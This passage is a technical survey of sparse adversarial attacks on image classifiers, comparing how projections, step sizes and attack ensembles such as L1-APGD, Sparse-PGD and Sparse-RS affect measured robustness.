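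With L1 projection and a budget of 1.7, the first step also gives (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), but the projection subtracts a threshold of 0.1 from each change, leaving (0.8, 0.7, 0.2). The third pixel keeps most of its gain. After five iterations the changes are (0.4, 0.3, 1.0), and the third pixel has gone from black to white. L0 projection, by contrast, compares a single step at the new pixel with the total that the old pixels have built up over many steps, so a pixel that enters early has an advantage unrelated to its current gradient.

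Locking can happen even on a linear loss. In the previous section's box example, the gradient is (3, 2, 1, 1) and the room to move is (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1). With a budget of two entries, the best choice is the first entry with either the third or the fourth, for a gain of 2.5. PGD with a step size of 0.1 begins with (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so projection keeps the first two entries. They grow to their limits of 0.5 and 0.4 and stay there, for a gain of 2.3. The third entry reaches 0.1 at every step, and projection sets it back to zero.

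A much larger step would avoid this. The exact L0 projection from Croce and Hein (2019) ranks pixels by how much squared distance is saved by keeping each change. For a single entry with a proposed change c and room r, the saving is c² if the change fits in the box and 2cr − r² if it doesn't. When the step is very large, the 2cr term dominates the second formula. Since c is then nearly proportional to the gradient, the projection ranks by gradient times room, which is the correct ranking on a linear loss. With a step size of 10 instead of 0.1, the example reaches a gain of 2.5 in one iteration and would also escape the locked support.

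On a real network, the attacker must choose between small steps, which lock in the early pixels, and large steps, whose effect the gradient may predict poorly. Restarting from another random perturbation gives a different initial support, but the new run can lock in the same way. Comparisons of PGD0 with other pixel-count attacks give some evidence of how often this happens on real networks.

L0 projection can also move two points further apart. Projection onto a convex set never does, and convergence proofs usually rely on that property. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) includes the proof for the L1 ball. For example, (0.9, 0.80, 0.79) and (0.9, 0.79, 0.80) are about 0.014 apart, but L0 projection with k = 2 turns them into (0.9, 0.80, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.80), which are 1.13 apart. A tiny difference in one step can therefore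 send two runs of the same attack to different supports, where locking may then keep them.

### The L1 ball and the box together

An image attack has to satisfy the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, as well as the norm budget. Two earlier L1 versions of PGD did this in two stages, first projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping the pixel values. The result always satisfies both constraints, since clipping only makes changes smaller, but it generally isn't the nearest point that does.

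Proposition 2.1 in *Mind the Box* gives the exact projection. Let cᵢ be the absolute change proposed for entry i and zᵢ the room that the entry has in that direction. Croce and Hein show that the nearest allowed perturbation changes entry i by

max(0, min(cᵢ − λ, zᵢ)),

with one number λ for the whole image. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the value that makes the changes add up to exactly ε. Each entry ends up in one of three states: at the edge of the box, reduced by λ, or back at its original value.

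The total change is piecewise linear in λ and falls as λ rises. Its slope changes only where an entry leaves the edge of the box (at λ = cᵢ − zᵢ) or reaches zero (at λ = cᵢ). To find λ, the algorithm sorts these 2d values, goes through them in increasing order until the total drops to the budget, and solves a linear equation on the last interval. This takes O(d log d) time, as it does for the plain L1 ball.

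Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010) had already derived this rule, with the same three states, in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, a preprint on general optimisation. Their motivating case was a signal sent to several receivers, each with its own maximum strength. They also proposed an algorithm whose worst-case running time is proportional to d. Croce and Hein's contribution was to apply the exact projection to adversarial attacks and analyse what the two-stage version loses.

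The running example shows the loss. The gradient is (3, 2, 1, 1), the room is (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1), the L1 budget is 1 and the step size is now 0.5. The first step from zero gives (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5) before any projection or rescaling.

- With exact projection, λ is 0.45 and the result is (0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05). This uses the whole budget and has a gain of 2.4, the highest possible.
- With the two-stage method, L1 projection gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which leaves the box. Clipping cuts the first change to 0.5, so the result is (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0), with a gain of 2 and a quarter of the budget unused.

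The L1 projection assigned a quarter of the budget to a change that the first entry could not make, which left less for entries that could still change. Clipping then discarded that quarter. In this example, each further iteration halves the second entry's change, from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.0625, so the gain falls towards 1.5 and the wasted share of the budget rises towards half. With a step size of 0.1, the loss is much smaller, and the two-stage attack settles on (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), with a gain of 2.3.

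Lemma 2.1 in the same paper makes this general. The exact projection always has an L1 norm at least as large as the two-stage result. The norm is strictly larger if the proposed perturbation is over budget, the plain L1 projection falls outside the box and the exact projection uses the full budget. (The lemma also covers one case in which the exact projection stays below the budget.)

The two-stage method pulls overshooting steps into the interior of the L1 ball, away from the surface where the perturbations with the highest loss usually lie. Croce and Hein conclude that the method "hides" part of the allowed set from the attack, but no allowed perturbation is strictly out of reach, because the method leaves every allowed perturbation unchanged.

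A simulation with random images and random gradients shows the size of this effect. For each number of changed entries, it compared the two methods on 100 samples after a step of L1 size ε. When a step changed fewer than about 50 entries, the two-stage result lay far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE, an earlier attack, changes 31 entries per step on CIFAR-10. Sparse steps are the most likely to push individual pixel values out of the box, so the two-stage method does worst on the steps that suit L1. The simulation measures distance, not attack success, but exact projection also strengthened most of the attacks in tests on trained networks.

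The order of operations matters less under the other norms. Under L-infinity, both the budget and the box limit each entry separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection. Under L2, the two-stage method is only approximate, but the usual budget of 0.5 is so small that few entries go far outside the box, whereas an L1 budget of 12 allows far larger changes to individual entries.

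Croce and Hein had a related problem when they adapted Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches, to L1. The L2 version creates a perturbation on the surface of the L2 ball and clips it to the box. The same approach did poorly for L1, so they tripled each proposed update before projecting it exactly. Tripling makes the perturbations sparser because it magnifies the differences between entries before the projection subtracts a common threshold from them. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) already fits an L1 budget of 1, but tripling it and projecting onto the L1 ball gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). Rescaling the tripled vector to the same budget would return the original (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

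### Cycles under L-infinity

Projection can also undo an attack's steps under L-infinity, the norm for which PGD is best regarded. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) reports that when PGD with a fixed step size fails to fool a model, it often ends up repeating a cycle of perturbations on the surface of the ball.

An example with two entries shows why. Let the budget be 1 and the step size 0.25, and suppose the loss is highest at the perturbation (1.3, 0.1), just outside the ball. The first entry reaches 1, and projection holds it there. The second entry should stop at 0.1, but a sign step always moves it by 0.25, so starting from 0 it alternates between 0 and 0.25.

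This kind of PGD has no momentum or randomness after its start, so a repeated perturbation leads to the same gradient and the same next step. An attack can therefore stop as soon as it repeats a perturbation, with no effect on the result. Doldo and colleagues tested this rule on 12 adversarially robust models, with up to 1,000 iterations per image and a step size of a quarter of the budget. It saved about 90% or more of the iterations on eight models and between 42% and 46% on two others. On the remaining two, both trained on CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), it saved less than 2%, so most failed attacks on those models had not repeated a perturbation within 1,000 iterations.

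Cycling seems to do much less harm than a locked L0 support. In the two-entry example, the attack circles close to the best allowed point and misses it by less than one step. The measured results are consistent with this, since plain PGD came within one percentage point of the robust accuracy found by a stronger ensemble of attacks on four of the five ImageNet models. The differences were up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. A locked L0 attack may be changing the wrong pixels, and a better choice is not guaranteed to be nearby.

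A repeated perturbation proves only that this run of PGD will never succeed, although Doldo and colleagues sometimes describe the inputs on which cycles form as robust.

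## Controlled comparisons under an L1 budget

On a linear loss, an L1 attack reaches the best perturbation only if its step suits its way of returning to the budget. Trained networks have curved losses, so it takes experiments to show how much each part of an attack matters. Ideally, an experiment would change one part and keep the rest of the attack, the model, the budget and the number of iterations the same. Published comparisons of L1 attacks seldom meet all of these conditions, and an apparent effect of the norm can come from how well the attack searches.

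### Moving several entries at once

The steepest L1 step changes a single entry, so an attack that takes 100 such steps from a clean CIFAR-10 image can change at most 100 of its 3,072 entries. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, call the step inefficient for this reason and change several entries at a time. They followed Tramèr and Boneh, who introduced an L1 version of PGD called SLIDE in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019).

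As Croce and Hein describe it, SLIDE ranks the entries by absolute gradient, keeps the top k and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign. This step is a compromise between the steepest direction for the L1 norm, which it matches when k = 1, and the steepest direction for the L-infinity norm, which it matches when k is the number of entries. The default k is 1% of the entries, or 31 for CIFAR-10. With an L1 budget of 12, the step has an L1 norm of 3.06, so each of the 31 entries moves by about 0.1. SLIDE then uses the two-stage method to bring the perturbation back within the budget.

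To test how much the choice of k matters, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five values of k on 12 CIFAR-10 models. They ran each value once per model for 100 iterations and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. The table shows five of the models. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and the last column gives the results for their own attack, L1-APGD, with the same number of iterations.

| Model trained against | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 31 | k = 92 | k = 307 | L1-APGD |
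|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 63.6% | 58.5% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 62.2% | 49.7% |
| L2 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 35.1% | 47.4% | 67.4% | 30.2% |
| L-infinity | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| L-infinity, with heavy gradient masking | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

On the fourth model, changing k alone moved the measured robust accuracy from 14.2% to 59.4%. The default was the best of the five values on eight of the 12 models. Three of the exceptions were trained on L1 perturbations, and on those SLIDE did best with 92 entries per step. The other exception was the model with gradient masking, where a ranking by gradient probably carries little information. A tester who fixes k in advance will therefore overstate the robustness of some models, and can't tell which ones without trying other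 values.

Even this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of entries changed per step from the effect of how far each one moves. If the L1 norm of the step stayed at 3.06 throughout, as the description suggests, each changed entry moved by about 1 with k = 3 and by only 0.01 with k = 307.

### How L1-APGD adapts its steps

L1-APGD keeps the form of SLIDE's step but chooses k and the step size separately for each image during the attack. It also replaces the two-stage method with exact projection. On CIFAR-10, it runs with a budget of 12.

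1. The first steps move a fifth of all entries, or 614, and have an L1 norm equal to the whole budget. Each entry therefore moves by about 0.02.
2. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack takes the perturbation with the highest loss so far, counts its changed entries and divides by 1.5. The next steps move that many entries.
3. If this number has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the step size goes back to the full budget and the attack continues from the best perturbation. Otherwise it divides the step size by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the budget.

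Suppose the best perturbation changes 300 entries, so the next steps change 200. If the previous steps changed 400, the search is still finding much sparser perturbations, and it uses the full step size of 12, or 0.06 per entry. If the previous steps changed 205 at full size, the sparsity has nearly settled, and the step size falls to 8, or 0.04 per entry.

Steps therefore start dense, to make quick progress, and usually become sparser. Croce and Hein observed that the final steps changed about 2ε entries on average, or 24 for a budget of ε = 12, although the number varied between models. This is close to the 24.67 entries that theory predicts for the box-aware step on random images. The rule does not use that number as a target, so the match mildly supports the theory.

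The full version of the attack also exceeds the budget for most of its iterations. It raises the loss within an L1 ball of radius 3ε for the first 30% of iterations, radius 2ε for the next 30% and radius ε for the last 40%. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects the current perturbation onto the smaller ball and continues from there. With a budget of ε = 12, the radii are 36, 24 and 12.

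Croce and Hein use this schedule because the perturbations with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where most entries are either unchanged or at the edge of the box. Finding such a face may take many iterations, but the same perturbations also lie inside the larger balls, where a search can move more freely. For example, once a budget of 12 is used up, any new change immediately takes budget away from the old ones. With a budget of 36, old and new changes can grow together, and projection removes the smaller ones later.

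### Separating the projection from the schedule

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection by running four attacks with both the exact and the two-stage version. Two were older attacks, SLIDE and the L1 attack from Maini and colleagues, and two were L1-APGD with and without the shrinking radius. Each attack ran for 100 iterations on two CIFAR-10 models, one trained against L1 attacks and one against L2. Exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. The older attacks improved slightly and L1-APGD improved a lot, with the clearest gains on the model trained against L2.

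The same experiment isolates the effect of the schedule, since L1-APGD ran with and without it under the same projection and for the same number of iterations. Shrinking the radius improved the results further, and the scheduled attack overtook the others after only a few steps inside the real budget. The two older attacks quickly stopped improving, and even without the schedule, L1-APGD did better with 25 iterations than they did with 100.

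Both results appear only as plotted curves for two models, so they show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size. The tables compare complete attacks. L1-APGD with the schedule left a lower robust accuracy than the best of the five values of k for each model on 11 of 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The exception was again the model with gradient masking.

Ten runs of SLIDE from different random starts still left a higher robust accuracy than one run of L1-APGD on the same 11 models, even though an image counted as broken if any of the ten runs succeeded. On the model trained against L-infinity, for example, robust accuracy was 8.7% after ten runs of SLIDE and 8.0% after one run of L1-APGD. Running time doesn't explain the difference, since 100 iterations on 1,000 images took about 25 seconds for SLIDE and 27 for L1-APGD.

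These figures combine the effects of the projection, the adaptive rules and the schedule. They may also include other differences, since SLIDE's original design has its own loss function and kind of random start, according to Shirian and colleagues. The evidence that L1-APGD is the better attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which of its parts make it better.

### L1-AutoAttack

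One good gradient attack can still fail where gradients mislead it, as the masked model shows. Croce and Hein therefore combined L1-APGD with other searches in L1-AutoAttack, which counts an input as broken if any of its four parts succeeds:

- five runs of L1-APGD that raise the usual cross-entropy loss;
- five runs that raise a second loss, which targets particular wrong classes;
- nine runs of FAB, a minimum-norm attack;
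- the L1 version of Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the model.

Robust accuracy on the masked model was 27.2% under all ten runs of L1-APGD combined, 20.2% under Square Attack alone, and 16.9% under the whole ensemble. For one model trained against L-infinity attacks, the original paper reported 59.6% robust accuracy under L1 attacks, but L1-AutoAttack reduced it to 7.6%.

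An ensemble built around one attack could miss the same adversarial examples as that attack. To check for this, Croce and Hein pooled five attacks from outside the ensemble, including SLIDE, and gave them more than twice the ensemble's total computation. At a budget of 12, robust accuracy was lower under L1-AutoAttack than under the pool on seven of the 12 models, equal on one, and higher by at most 0.7 points on the other four. Such close agreement between very different searches makes it less likely that many successful attacks were missed, at least on these models. Among the figures that matter for L1 training, L1-AutoAttack's largest shortfall was 0.6 points, on the model trained with L1-APGD itself. Croce and Hein suspect that the model had adapted slightly to that attack.

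### Capping the change to each entry

All these attacks choose how to divide the L1 budget among the entries. In an unreviewed preprint of October 2026, Shirian and colleagues restricted that choice by capping the change to each entry, tightening the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. The capped attacks kept their losses and update rules but projected exactly onto the set that satisfies the budget, the cap and the box constraint.

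The attacks were L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its budget as it runs. Each ran for 100 steps, without restarts, on six ordinarily trained models. Five are convolutional networks, and the sixth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The L1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate without a cap, and the second is the rate at the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped rate.

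| Model | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% → 92.7% (16/255) | 90.8% → 88.6% (32/255) | 96.0% → 92.3% (16/255) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.9% → 93.0% (8/255) | 89.3% → 88.1% (32/255) | 96.4% → 95.0% (16/255) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 93.9% (8/255) | 93.3% → 91.8% (32/255) | 96.2% → 92.4% (8/255) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 97.4% → 98.3% (2/255) | 91.4% → 87.3% (8/255) | 92.2% → 89.9% (2/255) |
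| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% → 85.0% (4/255) | 86.3% → 83.4% (8/255) | 89.7% → 88.8% (8/255) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5% → 67.3% (4/255) | 71.1% → 68.3% (8/255) | 76.0% → 74.0% (16/255) |

The median retention of 97% comes from these 18 settings and depends on the 95% rule. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% instead, the median cap rose from 8/255 to 32/255 and the largest rose from 32/255 to 64/255, which is still only a quarter of the distance from black to white.

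SLIDE's uncapped runs used the original projection and its capped runs used the exact one, so the comparison changes both the cap and the projection. The better projection may have offset some of the drop in success caused by the cap.

Shirian and colleagues also tested whether the cap seemed harmless only because the attacks had budget to spare. They measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that budget. For L1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 99.3% of the reruns also succeeded, but their median largest change was 0.31, compared with 0.06 under the cap. The uncapped attack therefore concentrated its changes even when a more spread-out perturbation of the same L1 norm would have worked.

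The capped perturbations were more even but still sparse. In the same test, the median effective number of changed entries, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², was 90 with the cap and 37 without it, out of 3,072. The largest 5% of entries accounted for nearly 99% of a typical capped perturbation's total change. So L1 attacks on these models don't need large individual changes, but the experiment doesn't show that they can spread their budget over the whole image. A perturbation with an effective count of 90 changes at least 30 colour pixels, so the typical capped one would exceed an L0 budget of 20 pixels, and success under an L1 budget is weak evidence of what an attacker could do within that L0 budget.

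On adversarially trained models, some attacks did need large individual changes.

### Clipping during the search or after it

In the preprint, Shirian and colleagues also compared two ways of enforcing a cap of 16/255, using 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They either ran the uncapped attack and clipped its finished perturbation, or applied the cap at every step through exact projection. The model, the L1 budget and the final limits were the same in both cases.

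Clipping after the search left L1-APGD with a success rate of 46.7% and FMN with 3.8%. Applying the cap during the search raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points. Once the search is over, the attack cannot reallocate the budget lost to clipping to other entries. The L1 attack that Modas and colleagues clipped to the valid pixel range failed in much the same way.

FMN is probably affected more because a minimum-norm perturbation only just changes the prediction, so almost any reduction in its size reverses the change. L1-APGD keeps increasing the loss within its budget, which leaves some margin.

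The gap is this large only when the uncapped attacks exceed the cap by a wide margin. Croce and Hein found a much smaller effect with the two-stage projection, which clips at every iteration and lets later steps partly compensate for the clipping.

### When a smaller set gives more successes

Every perturbation that satisfies a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect attack would succeed at least as often without a cap. On ViT-B/16, however, L1-APGD's success rate was 63.50% without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The model classified 800 clean images correctly, so on at least 122 of them the uncapped search failed even though the capped search found a perturbation that was allowed in both.

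L1-APGD beat SLIDE on all five convolutional networks, but on the transformer it was the weakest of the three uncapped attacks, behind SLIDE at 71.1% and FMN at 76.0%. Someone who tested the transformer with L1-APGD alone would have concluded that it withstood over a third of the attacks, even though at least 78.75% of the images had an adversarial version within the budget.

A weak uncapped search also inflates the retention figures, so a cap appears to lower the success rate less than it does. At the selected cap of 4/255, L1-APGD succeeded on 67.25% of the images, which is 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of its best rate. Measured against the best rate, this setting would have failed the 95% rule at that cap.

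One possible cause is L1-APGD's rule for choosing k. If the best perturbation soon becomes very sparse, later steps change few entries and may stop exploring. A cap of 32/255 per entry prevents this because the attack must change at least 160 entries to use an L1 budget of 20. No one has tested this explanation. The preprint doesn't state whether the runs used the shrinking radius, which might have helped the uncapped attack.

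More searching narrows such gaps, at least on a different network. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD five times against ResNet-50 on 700 ImageNet images and kept the highest-loss perturbation for each image.

| Search on ResNet-50 | No cap | Cap of 64/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, one run | 88.7% | 92.7% | 4.0 points |
| L1-APGD, best of five runs | 92.4% | 94.4% | 2.0 points |
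| FMN, 500 steps | 90.3% | 95.0% | 4.7 points |

Four more runs of L1-APGD halved the gap, which is consistent with an imperfect search, since the true gap can't be above zero. After five runs, there were still 18 images on which only the capped attack succeeded and four on which only the uncapped one did. Longer runs of FMN show a similar gap, so the problem isn't limited to L1-APGD. Shirian and colleagues did not repeat the check on the transformer, where the gap was almost four times as large.

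The finding about caps is better supported for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Without a cap, L1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 images and L1-APGD on 96.2%, so using L1-APGD alone missed few successful attacks. Running L1-APGD five times instead of once raised the success rate both with and without the cap, and the capped rate was still 95.8% of the uncapped rate.

### Norms between L1 and L2

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm itself. They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets, using values of p from 1 to 2, and measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. For each combination of model, dataset and p, they chose the budget that lowered accuracy to a third of its value on clean images. The study therefore compares the shape of perturbations from equally effective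 attacks.

The attacks were L1-APGD for p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. Boreiko and colleagues published Auto-Frank-Wolfe in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022). Each iteration finds the allowed perturbation with the largest predicted gain and moves the current perturbation part of the way towards it. The allowed set is convex, so every point on the way is also allowed and no projection is needed.

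The target of each move is the steepest step for that p inside the box. With gradient wᵢ and room zᵢ, it changes entry i by

sign(wᵢ) · min(zᵢ, c·|wᵢ|^(1/(p−1))),

with the constant c set so that the perturbation uses the budget. Moving a quarter of the way towards the target multiplies all existing changes by 0.75, much as rescaling would. The objection to rescaling doesn't apply here, though, because the attack moves towards the best point for the right norm and not along the raw gradient.

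The exponent 1/(p−1) is undefined at p = 1, so Duhme and colleagues approximated L1 with p = 1.01 and found smaller values of p numerically unstable. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, so an entry whose gradient is 1% smaller than another's changes only 37% as much, as long as neither reaches the edge of the box.

Two of the sparsity measures take the size of each change into account. The Gini index is high when a few entries account for most of the total change. The Hoyer measure is based on ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ and runs from 0, when all changes are equal in size, to 1, when only one entry changes. Both are less sensitive to tiny changes than L0 is. If a perturbation changes 100 of 3,072 entries by 0.1, adding 0.0001 to all the others raises the number of changed entries from 100 to 3,072 but lowers the Hoyer measure only from about 0.835 to 0.829.

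Sparsity generally fell by both measures as p rose from 1 to 2, but it peaked near p = 1.3. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest sparsity in the range. Single-step theory doesn't predict such a peak, because on a linear loss without the box constraint, the steepest step becomes steadily more concentrated as p falls towards 1.

At the L1 end, Frank-Wolfe with p = 1.01 changed a smaller percentage of pixels than L1-APGD for most models. The comparison is unclear for the Gini and Hoyer measures of sparsity because the paper describes the same curves in conflicting ways. One passage calls L1-APGD noticeably less sparse than Frank-Wolfe, and a later one calls it more sparse.

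Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the two attacks behaving differently. Switching attacks can explain a jump from p = 1 to p = 1.01, but Frank-Wolfe produced all the results on both sides of p = 1.3, so something else must shape the curve there.

The way the study sets its budgets might contribute to the loss of sparsity near p = 1. There, each Frank-Wolfe target puts almost the whole budget on a few entries, and the search may make poor progress. It would then need a larger budget to lower accuracy to the same level, and a larger budget fills more entries because none can change by more than 1. The optimiser would therefore make the perturbations less sparse, even though the norm favours sparse ones. The study includes no test that separates the optimiser's effect from the norm's.

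A similar doubt applies to their conclusion that transformers, and ViTs in particular, are inherently more robust to attacks with small p. Part of their evidence is that such attacks changed a high percentage of a ViT's input pixels. But Shirian and colleagues found that on a model of this kind, ViT-B/16, an L1 search can miss many perturbations within its budget. A ViT may look resistant to sparse changes partly because the usual attacks are bad at finding them.

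A Frank-Wolfe attack can use p = 1 instead of p = 1.01. The allowed perturbation with the largest predicted gain is then the box-aware step, which needs only a sort to compute. Comparing this version with L1-APGD, using the same loss, budget and number of gradient computations, would directly test the effect of the optimiser while holding the norm fixed.

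## Controlled comparisons under a limit on changed pixels

Under an L1 budget, an attack can start with a dense perturbation and make it sparser. A limit of k changed pixels rules this out, because every perturbation the attack tests must already be sparse. The four attacks in this section work within a fixed pixel limit, but differ in how they choose the pixels and in whether they check that a new perturbation is better before adopting it.

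### PGD0 takes a dense step and keeps k pixels

Croce and Hein made PGD0 by combining ordinary gradient steps with their exact projection onto the L0 set. One iteration has two stages.

1. Scale the gradient so that its L1 norm equals the step size, and add it to the current image. This changes nearly every entry.
2. Project the result, which keeps the changes at k pixels and undoes all others.

Later comparisons use a step size of 120,000/255, or about 471. This is an average change of 0.15 for each of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image, though the entries with the largest gradients change much more. Steps of this size should reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that the first k pixels exclude all others.

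Croce and Hein presented PGD0 as a fast attack, not the strongest. It took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while CornerSearch, from the same paper, took 3.6 seconds. CornerSearch uses no gradients. It tries all eight extreme colours (each channel at either 0 or 1) at every pixel, ranks these single-pixel changes by their measured effect on the class scores, and then tests random combinations drawn mostly from the top of the ranking.

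With a budget of ten pixels, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 7.0% under PGD0 and 2.2% under CornerSearch. The gaps on MNIST were much larger, and neither attack was always stronger. With 15 pixels, one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 60.0% under PGD0 and 0.0% under CornerSearch, while another network had 34.0% under PGD0 and 55.4% under CornerSearch.

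### Sparse-PGD separates the pixels from their values

PGD0 uses the size of a pixel's change both to set the pixel's new colour and to decide whether the pixel stays in the support. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD separates these decisions by storing a proposed change for every entry of the image and a score for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and only those pixels take on their stored changes.

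1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation, for all pixels.
2. Move the stored changes by 0.25 along the gradient's signs and clip them so that the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The mask already limits the number of pixels, so no other limit applies to the stored changes.
3. Raise or lower each pixel's score according to its gradient multiplied by its stored change, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the pixel were in the mask.
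4. Select the k pixels with the highest scores. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row and the attack still hasn't succeeded, replace all the scores with random ones.

Sparse-PGD's scores make support locking less likely. PGD0 resets a dropped pixel's change to zero, but Sparse-PGD keeps the scores of unselected pixels. The score of a pixel outside the mask can therefore rise a little at every iteration until it exceeds the score of a pixel inside.

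This works only if the stored change has the right sign. Suppose brightening an unselected pixel would raise the loss, but its stored change is −0.5, which would darken it. Its score then falls, although the pixel is useful. The second step of the projected variant updates only pixels in the mask, so the stored change stays at −0.5. The unprojected variant updates the stored changes of all pixels. After three iterations, this pixel's stored change has gone from −0.5 to 0.25, and its score starts to rise.

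The unprojected variant also has a weakness, because it adjusts the colours of unselected pixels using gradients from an image in which those pixels haven't changed, and the gradients may be different once they have. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at refining a perturbation and the unprojected one as better at exploring, and they use both.

### What each part of Sparse-PGD contributes

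Zhong and Liu built the projected variant from PGD0 one part at a time, and each row of the table adds one part to the row above. They tested each version with a limit of 20 changed pixels on a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained under an L1 budget.

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Pixel values and mask updated separately | 58.0% |
| Mask selected from continuous scores | 33.9% |
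| Scores redrawn when the mask stalls | 18.1% |

Separating the values from the mask made the attack weaker at first, because a mask of zeros and ones is hard to improve in small steps. Adding continuous scores then lowered robust accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, and redrawing them lowered it by another 15.8. Both changes help new pixels enter the support (the set of changed pixels), so the results fit the argument that PGD0 fails because its support stops changing.

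The exact settings matter much less. Robust accuracy was 18.1% with a redraw after one stalled iteration and 18.5% with a redraw after ten. It stayed between 18.1% and 21.0% for step sizes from a quarter of the default to four times the default.

This experiment covers a single model, and Zhong and Liu added the parts in only one order, so each part's contribution could differ with another model or order. The PGD0 baseline is also weaker than it could be. In the main comparison, PGD0 had five restarts and extra runs aimed at particular wrong classes, and it reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 37.1%, which is still 19 points higher than under Sparse-PGD.

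### Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses neither gradients nor projection. It needs only the model's class scores, and it searches for changes that lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the model has misclassified the image.

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
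2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of new pixels random extreme colours.
3. Run the model on the result. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat the last two steps, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Every candidate has exactly k changed pixels and valid colours, so no projection is needed. The attack never moves to a worse perturbation. Under a typical setting with a budget of 20 pixels, it swaps 16 pixels per step at first and one per step near the end.

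Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with PGD0 on an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50, allowing each attack to change up to 50 of the 50,176 pixels. Robust accuracy was 4.2% under Sparse-RS and 18.8% under PGD0, although only PGD0 used the gradient. It was 28.0% under CornerSearch, which was tested on a smaller sample and made 60 times as many queries as Sparse-RS. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with a limit of 24 pixels, robust accuracy was 14.3% and 19.0% under Sparse-RS, and 31.3% and 27.3% under PGD0. Croce and colleagues attributed the gap between Sparse-RS and PGD0 to the discrete structure of the L0 set, which doesn't suit continuous optimisation.

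However, a blind search needs many queries. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS becomes much weaker with fewer than about 100 iterations, and that Sparse-PGD usually does much better than Sparse-RS below 1,000. Random search did relatively well when the pixel budget k was small, but Sparse-PGD overtook it as k and the number of possible supports grew.

### Sparse-AutoAttack combines three searches

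Neither Sparse-PGD nor Sparse-RS was always the stronger attack when each ran for 10,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu tested them on two networks with the same architecture, both trained with images from a diffusion model but against perturbations bounded in different norms. Sparse-RS was stronger on one network, where it left 6.7% robust accuracy and the better Sparse-PGD variant left 9.9%. On the other, Sparse-PGD was stronger, leaving 12.0% compared with 14.9% for Sparse-RS.

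They therefore combined the attacks in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which runs the unprojected variant of Sparse-PGD, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS. Each attack has 10,000 iterations and runs only on inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. sAA reduced the robust accuracy of these two networks to 5.9% and 10.2%. Both are lower than any single attack achieved, so the attacks must have broken partly different inputs.

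A backward pass, which computes a gradient, requires roughly as much computation as two forward passes. If one unit of computation is 10,000 forward passes, each Sparse-PGD run takes three units and Sparse-RS takes one. An input that survives both Sparse-PGD runs and Sparse-RS therefore takes seven units, while one that the first attack breaks quickly requires very little computation.

### GRS proposes swaps from the gradient

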